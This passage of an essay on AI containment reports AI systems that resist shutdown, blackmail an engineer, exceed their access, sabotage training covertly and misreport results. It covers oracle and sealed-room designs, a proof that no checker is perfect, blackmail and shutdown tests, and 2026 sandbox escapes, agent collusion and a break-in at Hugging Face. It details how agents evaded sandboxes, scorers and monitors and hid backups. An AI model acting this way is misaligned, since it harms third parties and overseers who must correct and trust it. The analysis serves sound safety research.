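3. In 99 cases out of 100 the answer survives. The oracle gets a reward of 0, its keepers shut it down, and only then do they read the answer.
4. In the remaining case, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, compares that with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

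In symbols,

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the process erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a score for accuracy.

Suppose the oracle writes a plea for its freedom instead of a forecast. If people read the plea, it may well move them, but the oracle's reward is already fixed at 0. If the process erases the plea, the automatic system scores it poorly as a forecast. So the plea never earns more than an honest forecast and sometimes earns less. The idea resembles the 2010 proposal for an oracle that acts as if nobody will read its answers, but it needs only a rule for giving rewards, not a change to a utility function.

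The scoring rule has to give the oracle its highest expected score when it answers honestly. The negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², does this. If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10, an oracle that answers 7 scores −9 on average, while an oracle that answers 10 scores −18. The oracle must have no influence over the random process, since it may prefer a score of 0 to the score it expects after an erasure.

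Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network's errors fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction. An oracle rewarded for being right after people had read its answer would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because the company would then make 10.5.

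People often need a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that warnings of future risks ought to turn out false, because somebody acts on them. If an oracle predicts the flood damage a town would suffer if nobody read the warning, the town has a reason to build a wall.

The design has several drawbacks. It works only for questions that an automatic system can mark. If doctors want to know whether a treatment works, somebody must actually try the treatment whenever an answer is erased, or the oracle won't be rewarded for getting it right. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if 1 per cent of answers are erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. At that rate, people also never see one warning in a hundred, which could be the flood warning.

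The keepers can't make up for a lost warning by asking a second oracle. The first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, instead of a world without any forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. People then lose no answers, but they also have no real erasures against which to check the forecasts.

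The oracle has no motive to influence its readers, but it may have a motive to exploit a fault in the automatic system that marks its answers. For questions that an automatic system can't mark, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an oracle that picks from a short list of safe answers. For example, it might choose one research project from a list. The funders pay for that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project does than the random one. People read these answers before the oracle gets its reward, so only the short list protects them. If they split a longer answer between two oracles, the halves may be safe separately but form a dangerous message together.

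### A sealed room with the operator inside

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) wanted a person to score the AI's answers, so that people could ask it for an argument or a research plan. They proposed shutting that person in with the machine.

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. It puts text on a screen, and an operator in the room replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step in it earns 0. The agent tries to maximize its reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

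Suppose an episode has 60 steps, and after 20 the agent could persuade the operator to leave and connect it to the internet. It would lose its chance of reward in the other 40 steps, and nothing it did outside could add to its reward from the first 20. It would do better to keep the operator in the room and earn high rewards until the end. The argument doesn't rely on the operator to act as a guard, so it holds even if the operator is easy to persuade.

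It does require the agent to believe that events outside can't affect its rewards, and Cohen and colleagues saw how the agent might come to believe otherwise. The computer stores each reward in its memory. The agent could suppose that its reward is the number the operator gives, or that it is the number in memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both ideas fit all the agent's experience. But if the second is right, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the stored number.

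To make the agent prefer the first idea, Cohen and colleagues penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. If a model needs ten extra units to keep track of events outside, a β of 0.5 makes its starting probability about a thousand times lower, and a β of 0.1 makes it ten billion times lower. A model of the room alone doesn't need those extra units, because it can compute what happened elsewhere after the episode ends.

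They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have changed. Their theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on benign models for good approaches 1. It depends on these assumptions:

- The truth about the world is among the models the agent considers.
- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than a true one.
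- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer some evidence for the second in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, using ten simple control tasks and games. They took the smallest neural network that had done better than the median on each, and found that larger environments tended to need wider networks. The relation was loose. Two versions of a walking task each described the environment with 24 numbers, but one network was 400 units wide and the other 1,600. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't test the exact claim, which is about adding an outside world to a room that the agent must model anyway.

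The theorem does not establish how long the agent takes to settle on benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They admit that this part of the argument is informal.

Even a benign agent has a reason to be convincing rather than correct, because it gets its reward before anyone can test its ideas. An operator has to score a plan for a cancer drug without knowing whether the drug works. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, since people can discover errors later and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. But if a plan has a harmful side effect that the operator can't see, the agent has no reason to remove it.

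They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it full marks, and it wouldn't care enough about the outside to withdraw the threat. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Doing nothing is hard, though, if the operator doesn't know which ordinary action would cause the damage.

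The room Cohen and colleagues designed has a glass box for the operator, surrounded by two concrete boxes with a near-vacuum inside each. The operator types by blocking laser beams and can't reach the computer. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues compare this risk favourably with a coal miner's. The agent has no reason to provoke the explosion, because its rewards never fall below 0 and its objective gives no weight to what a copy or successor might achieve afterwards.

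### The proof that no checker can be perfect

Instead of sealing a system in, keepers might check what it is about to do and allow only what is harmless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no program can do this perfectly for every program. They relied on Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. The proof goes like this:

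1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Running *T* by itself harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if *T* finishes, and harms nobody if *T* runs for ever.
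5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* finishes.
6. This would work for every *T* and *I*, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no perfect checker.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and do at least one harmful thing. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

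The conclusion depends on their definition of containment, which requires a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A laboratory could meet the first requirement without the second by running only programs that have been proved safe. It would turn away many harmless programs, but it wouldn't have to determine whether every program is safe. Complete isolation doesn't require a perfect checker either. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that it is possible, but only by giving up the machine's benefits.

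The theorem also doesn't show that any particular program is beyond checking. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but grants that they can verify and fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run for ever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled which five-state machines eventually stop, using a computer-checked proof, even though no single method can do this for machines of every size.

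Alfonseca and colleagues reply that existing verification methods work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence would need powerful sensors, a general programming language and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Their claim about verification is reasonable for the methods of 2021, but the theorem doesn't establish it. A general language can express programs that nobody can check, but developers don't have to write those programs.

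The same theorem applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. If keepers accept an approximate checker, it will have an error rate that may be very small but can't be zero.

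In practice, large AI systems are hard to check less because of Turing's result than because harm has no precise definition. Engineers can prove that a program will never open a network connection because they can state exactly what that means. Nobody has defined as exactly what it means for an answer to mislead its reader. A laboratory that ran only programs it had proved harmless could run the noughts-and-crosses player but not today's language models.

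## From 2022: Tests of whether language models pressure their keepers or try to leave

Developers can't prove that a language model is harmless, so they have to test it. Since 2025 researchers have built tests that give a model a reason and a means to resist its keepers. But people had started taking models' side before then, outside any test and without any sign that a model had planned it.

### Sympathy for LaMDA and GPT-4o

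In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was checking the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language. After months of talking to it, he decided it was sentient. In June he published an edited conversation in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off, and he said he had found it a lawyer at its request. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

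Babcock and colleagues had warned of a similar case in 2016, in which an employee helps a system for ideological reasons. Lemoine didn't copy the program out, but he broke his employer's rules for its sake. He also knew far more about such systems than most people, so technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect a keeper from sympathy.

His experience shows much less about LaMDA. A language model continues a conversation in a way that fits what came before, and Lemoine had told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. If his question had assumed the opposite, LaMDA might have given the opposite answer. LaMDA could also only produce text, so no one could compare its answers with its actions.

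In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users protested losing GPT-4o, which some of them described as a friend or partner. Although these users had no access to OpenAI's machines, they persuaded the company to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

This could happen without GPT-4o wanting it. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, so people can grow fond of a model that has no plan to survive. Their fondness gives a laboratory much the same difficulty in switching the model off as if the model had planned it. A model that did have a plan could use people's sympathy, and researchers have to give it a choice to find out whether it would.

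### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. It could pressure people only by using that secret and sending a message. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement.

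Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme version of the test, most models cancelled an emergency alert and let an executive die when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's plans.

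The models often gave the sort of reason Omohundro would have predicted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that had the goal of serving American interests. It called blackmail an ethical grey area but went ahead because "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability".

In one control condition, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This fits the theory less well, because an agent of the kind Bostrom described might not mind being replaced by a successor that shared its goals. Some models doubted the claim about the replacement, and others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must harm it. A few directly cited the importance of self-preservation. Explicit instructions against such behaviour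 did not stop it completely.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options. The percentages therefore show how models behave in this position, but not how often they would get into it. Suppose a company runs a million agents, and one in 100,000 comes across both a plan to replace it and a secret it could use. Ten agents would then be in this position, and at a rate of 96 per cent, nine or ten of them would send a threat. Blackmail would be very rare per agent, but the company would still have to deal with it.

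*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that no researcher had set up. An autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun had offered code to a public software project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. He wasn't its keeper and its survival wasn't at stake, but it had put pressure on a person who stood in its way.

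### Why later models stopped

The 2025 blackmail rates are out of date for Anthropic's models. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test.

Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when such a model was left alone with access to a company's email, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in that story would do. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

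They then compared ways of training the model not to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across three tests, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which the AI gives a user careful advice about an ethical problem, reduced it to about 1 per cent, even though the AI in those chats faces no temptation itself.

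Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 got perfect scores after Anthropic trained them directly on scenarios resembling the test. Opus 4.5 also scored zero, but without that training, which is better evidence that its behaviour had changed in general. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. They add that they can't rule out other situations in which Opus 4.5 would do harm.

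The finding about stories supports the common objection that the models were only playing a part, which may well be true of Claude Opus 4. But a role-playing model that controls a real email account still sends a real threat, and the engineer who receives it is no better off. The objection matters more for predicting what will change the behaviour. If a model copied the behaviour from fiction, better stories should reduce it. In a separate experiment, documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, mixed with stories of AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. A goal that a model pursued in all circumstances would probably be harder to remove.

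A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, which is a problem for keepers who plant a honeypot too. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented its awareness of being tested. This suggests that the original rate of 0 depended partly on the model detecting the test, though the suppression might have disturbed something else as well.

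### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test with no secrets to exploit. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

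The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a different account of Grok 4, reporting that its resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test. Palisade considered a survival tendency and unclear instructions as possible causes, but thought they "can't be the whole explanation".

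Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained most of this behaviour. The same user had told the models to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without saying which took priority. In the researchers' version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 7 per cent of runs when it had no warning about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when the user had told it beforehand to allow one. This standard was stricter than Palisade's because it counted even a brief look round before complying as a failure. When the user made the priority clear and explained how to comply, the model did so in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the notice added that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came after it had finished its work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results with the clearer instructions.

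A thousand runs without a failure suggest that the failure rate is very low in that setup, but they don't show what the model would do in another. The model's written reasoning also suggested that it often treated the test as a puzzle. In 89 per cent of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Recognising a test can therefore make a model's behaviour look worse as well as better.

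These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models value survival for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against the argument from instrumental goals. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much like Omohundro's chess robot, which has no instruction to put its maker's wish to turn it off before chess. Present models mostly follow such an instruction when a keeper gives it clearly. The remaining danger is that keepers may forget to give other instructions the model needs.

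Thorstad wouldn't draw strong conclusions about catastrophe from Palisade's work. It is a single study of a single task in which resisting does no real harm, and once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance came from one model. He is right that it doesn't show a model would resist shutdown when people's lives depended on it. But with the original instructions, three of the most capable models from two companies resisted, and people often give instructions no clearer than those.

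### When another model is the keeper

In experiments at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, models also acted to stop people from shutting down other models. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had got on well. Google DeepMind had found that models nearly stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the prompt didn't stress the importance of their goal, and that companies hardly ever use such language in their prompts. Dawn Song, one of the Californian researchers, said that her team's prompts hadn't used such language either.

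Another Fortune article (2026) gives the team's possible explanations, including patterns copied from people who protect their loved ones and a general reluctance to harm other agents. A model that protects others has a reason to resist even when its own future is safe. This matters because companies now use models to supervise other models, whereas Yampolskiy wanted only unintelligent programs to guard an AI.

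In a related test, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Mythos Preview to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help run an experiment meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that transcripts with this label would help to train the refusals out of future models, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that transcripts with the other label would be used this way, it mislabelled the same transcripts only 17 per cent of the time.

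Giving the models a way to decline greatly reduced the errors, but Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 4 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 27 per cent. Models from other companies were mostly far more accurate, though Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to favour, and other models might have mislabelled transcripts about other causes. A laboratory that adds a second copy of the same model as a guard therefore gains little, because both copies are likely to favour the same causes.

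In another of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a fictional research team and objected to an experiment that it thought would stop another model from withdrawing consent. After the team overruled it, Gemini secretly made the training run ineffective, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project's leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 trials, 11 of them covertly. Of the eleven other models, one interfered covertly, in a single trial, while most interfered openly in at least some trials.

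In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. If it was merely playing along with a suspected test, those rates should have differed more. But 20 runs are too few to be sure, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

### A model with a good cause and a hesitant employee

The case that most resembles an escape through a keeper involved no threat. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 play Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic. Atlas found an old test suggesting that the company was about to overstate how well its new model resisted misuse. It told the team and then the company's leaders, who said they had investigated and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this. But after the release, a colleague resigned and the old results disappeared. Atlas then tried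 to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was worried but afraid of losing her job. It gave her evidence she wouldn't otherwise have found, explained how someone could pass it on, and promised that if she acted, "You wouldn't be alone." It also told her several times that she didn't have to do anything, and warned her about the risks. Finally, it helped her word a question to look like ordinary curiosity, and she posted the question in a channel that other companies could read.

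Atlas was trying to correct a misleading safety claim, a better motive than most in the AI-box games. It had power because it was useful and Jenny trusted it. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count how often models do this. They counted only cases in which a model itself sent confidential information out, which happened in nine of 260 runs across 13 models.

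Another model played Jenny and all the other people. It had instructions never to suggest going outside the company, so the idea came from Atlas. But those instructions also mean the scenario can't show whether a real employee would have given in. Experiments on persuasion have tested real people, though not as keepers.

In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants talked to either a person or an AI that was trying to change their minds, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to make up evidence. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all with their usual safety settings.

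In both cases the researchers told the model whom to persuade and of what, so the results concern its ability, not its intentions. Changing an opinion is also easier than getting a trained keeper to break a rule when doing so could get them fired. But a keeper may talk to a model every working day, and Atlas needed only one small favour. Yudkowsky's opponents doubted that any text could move a determined person. These experiments don't refute that, but they do remove the reassuring assumption that a machine would be less persuasive than a skilled human player.

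### When the way out is easy

Models have sometimes tried to preserve themselves without involving a person. In a scenario based on the MJ Rathbun case, Lynch and colleagues told Gemini to comply gracefully with any shutdown. When its operator asked it to finish up, Gemini wrote, "First, I need to back myself up." It put its memory files on a public site and asked readers to copy them. When told to remove the files, it took down the visible request but secretly made another copy.

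Gemini had copied its notes but not its weights. If Arbel and colleagues are right that an agent may consist partly of its memories, the notes could be the part worth saving, but they have no effect until someone gives them to a model. Lynch and colleagues describe this case as one transcript from a search for striking failures, and they don't report how often it happens.

Anthropic has run a large-scale test, called Siren, of whether models leave a sandbox during routine work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how a model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Nobody threatens the model or gives it power over anyone. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the test uses 26 kinds of faulty sandbox inside a stronger one. Some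 tasks sound urgent, but the model is never given permission to leave.

Across more than 1,700 scenarios, the Claude 5.5 models and Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside their confinement, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of cases. They misused what they found much less often. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives a rate of misuse between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for the latest models, compared with 25.8 per cent for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that training models to respect boundaries probably helped, but isn't sure what else did.

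The lower figure is more useful for judging whether the model can be trusted with a password, and the higher one for designing a container, because a model that goes outside for a harmless reason has still got past the barrier. Like the *Super Mario* program that Babcock and colleagues imagined, these models may have no aim beyond their task. Neither figure is a forecast for ordinary use, because the sandboxes were deliberately weak and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

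Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits to the models, and told them to stop and report when they lacked permission. This alone reduced attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 per cent. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weak points, and had an automatic check review each command before it ran. With all three measures, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. Anthropic still advises developers to repair the sandbox, because the measures work only if the model cooperates or the check detects that it hasn't.

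## 2026: Escapes from test environments at AI companies

Anthropic weakened the sandboxes in its Siren test on purpose. In 2026, models also escaped sandboxes that their developers had expected to contain them, and some of these models broke into other organisations' computers.

### An email from Claude Mythos Preview

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes the first widely reported case, which occurred in a safety test that Anthropic disclosed in April. Claude Mythos Preview had been instructed to try to escape from a restricted sandbox. The model reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge, who learned of the escape from that message. It also published details of what it had done.

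According to the news digest Mentat, this was an early internal version of the model, and the test computer was separate from the systems that held its weights. Because the model had been told to escape, the test showed that it could get out of a sandbox but reveals little about whether it would have tried without being told to. The model did go beyond the request by publishing the details, which could have helped others do the same. The researcher found out only because the model reported its success, so a model that hid its escape might have had some time before anyone noticed.

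### Notes on a shared server

At OpenAI, agents escaped without being asked to. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the escapes to 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't reach. It tried to get online through a shared server that supplied software to the sandboxes. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which also lacked something it needed, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, and by 26 May some had used what they learned from each other to reach the internet.

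Some agents also left messages on a public German wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the messages were about getting round restrictions and preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. In June, while the wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

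OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the shared server, and an alarm went off the next day. The staff on call traced the alarm to a hacking test called ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response hadn't realized that the agents were communicating with each other.

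In July, OpenAI disclosed another case, involving a research model built to work alone for hours or days. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* describes how the model found an improvement on a public benchmark. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model tried to do both. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then used the flaw to post the code publicly. As in Palisade's shutdown tests, the model had two conflicting instructions, but here one clearly limited what it was allowed to do.

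### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. In July OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents at once. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the agents' full ability. Some agents had enough computing time to work for days.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up in their discussions as a solved one.

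The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. It describes an agent that decided on 8 July that its task couldn't be done as intended. The agent noticed that other agents were using the rebuilt server and left a message asking for ideas. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. About 1,200 eventually took part, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

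The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. They could have submitted these flags and got perfect scores. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the flaws to get its flag. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

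This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and on 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's systems. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one part of those systems to having administrator powers over several. They also downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could already use.

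Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data had been affected.

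On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI to agents attacking its own research computers. Some had regained administrator control of the shared server using keys that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, realised that the two incidents were connected and stopped the ExploitGym tests. Agents had first run commands at Hugging Face nine days earlier.

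OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. There is no sign that agents had hidden this version, yet OpenAI needed six more days to find it on its own computers. This suggests how hard it would be to find a copy that a system had hidden on somebody else's computer. OpenAI encrypted the weights and put them in restricted storage instead of destroying them, so it now has to guard them.

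### More escapes, in July and September

Other testers had similar incidents that month. On 28 July the British government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models and, according to OpenAI, contained the activity within about an hour. The next day Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that models in one of its hacking exercises had reached the public internet. Irregular had told them they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that models from Anthropic and Meta had also reached real organisations during tests.

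In August OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring, but another agent got out on 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the agent was working on an information-search task and wasn't supposed to have internet access, but found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions and stopped running its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, so it began on the day of the escape, whereas in July agents had used their message board for eleven days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop them.

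The September agent did much less than the July agents, and nobody has reported that it attacked anyone. But it may not have been the only one. Kahn also reports that the research company Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

### Did anyone persuade a keeper?

No model in these accounts persuaded a keeper to release it. The agents got out through software faults and setup mistakes, much as Babcock and colleagues had imagined with their *Super Mario* program. This doesn't show that persuasion would have failed, because the agents had easier ways out and hardly tried it.

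One agent that had gained access to an email account did consider writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the other agents for permission, and one of them vetoed the plan as social engineering. The first agent obeyed. Wijk and colleagues point out that this was a strange objection, since both agents were part of a group engaged in hacking. The veto may reflect training that taught the models more firmly to avoid manipulating people than to avoid breaking into computers.

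Some agents used other people's accounts to request access to private datasets. One chose an account that looked well established because its requests were more likely to be approved. A few requests succeeded. If the datasets' owners approved these requests themselves, they gave agents access without knowing who was asking, though they weren't the AI's keepers. Another agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic.

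The agents mostly pressured each other. Some looked for agents with little computing time left and urged them to end their own runs in experiments that might help the rest. One that hesitated was told that it had no score left to lose and that the information could save hundreds of others.

OpenAI's staff, including experts in computer security, helped the agents without being asked. They connected thousands of sandboxes to one server, let a test continue after an alarm and restarted the hacking tests after a break-in. The 2017 *Guidelines* had warned that actions that free a system can look harmless to the people who take them.

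### Survival or the task?

Some agents hesitated to end their runs for each other, as would be expected if they valued their own survival. One had a lot of computing time left and worried about giving up its chance of success. But it believed the scorer would fail it anyway, and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This resembles the earlier case of a system that gains from its own destruction because a copy survives elsewhere. A run that can no longer succeed is worth little to the agent, and ending it may help others. But Bostrom's machine accepts termination so that its successor can pursue the same goal, whereas many of these agents helped others with different tasks. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents when it had an approved tool for it. The model seems to have carried the habit over to situations where it had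 no such tool and wasn't supposed to collaborate.

Some agents also tried to make their own containers restart. A restart would have erased recent parts of their transcripts, including evidence of cheating, but left their messages on the shared server. One agent that volunteered to try this permanently stopped responding. Wijk and colleagues found no deliberate restart that had worked by 13 July. These attempts resemble Bostrom's idea of a useful malfunction, except that the agents wanted to deceive an automatic scorer rather than an engineer.

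The assigned task explains more of their behaviour. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an agent which had left its sandbox went on to reach systems linked to the test it was supposed to solve. The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

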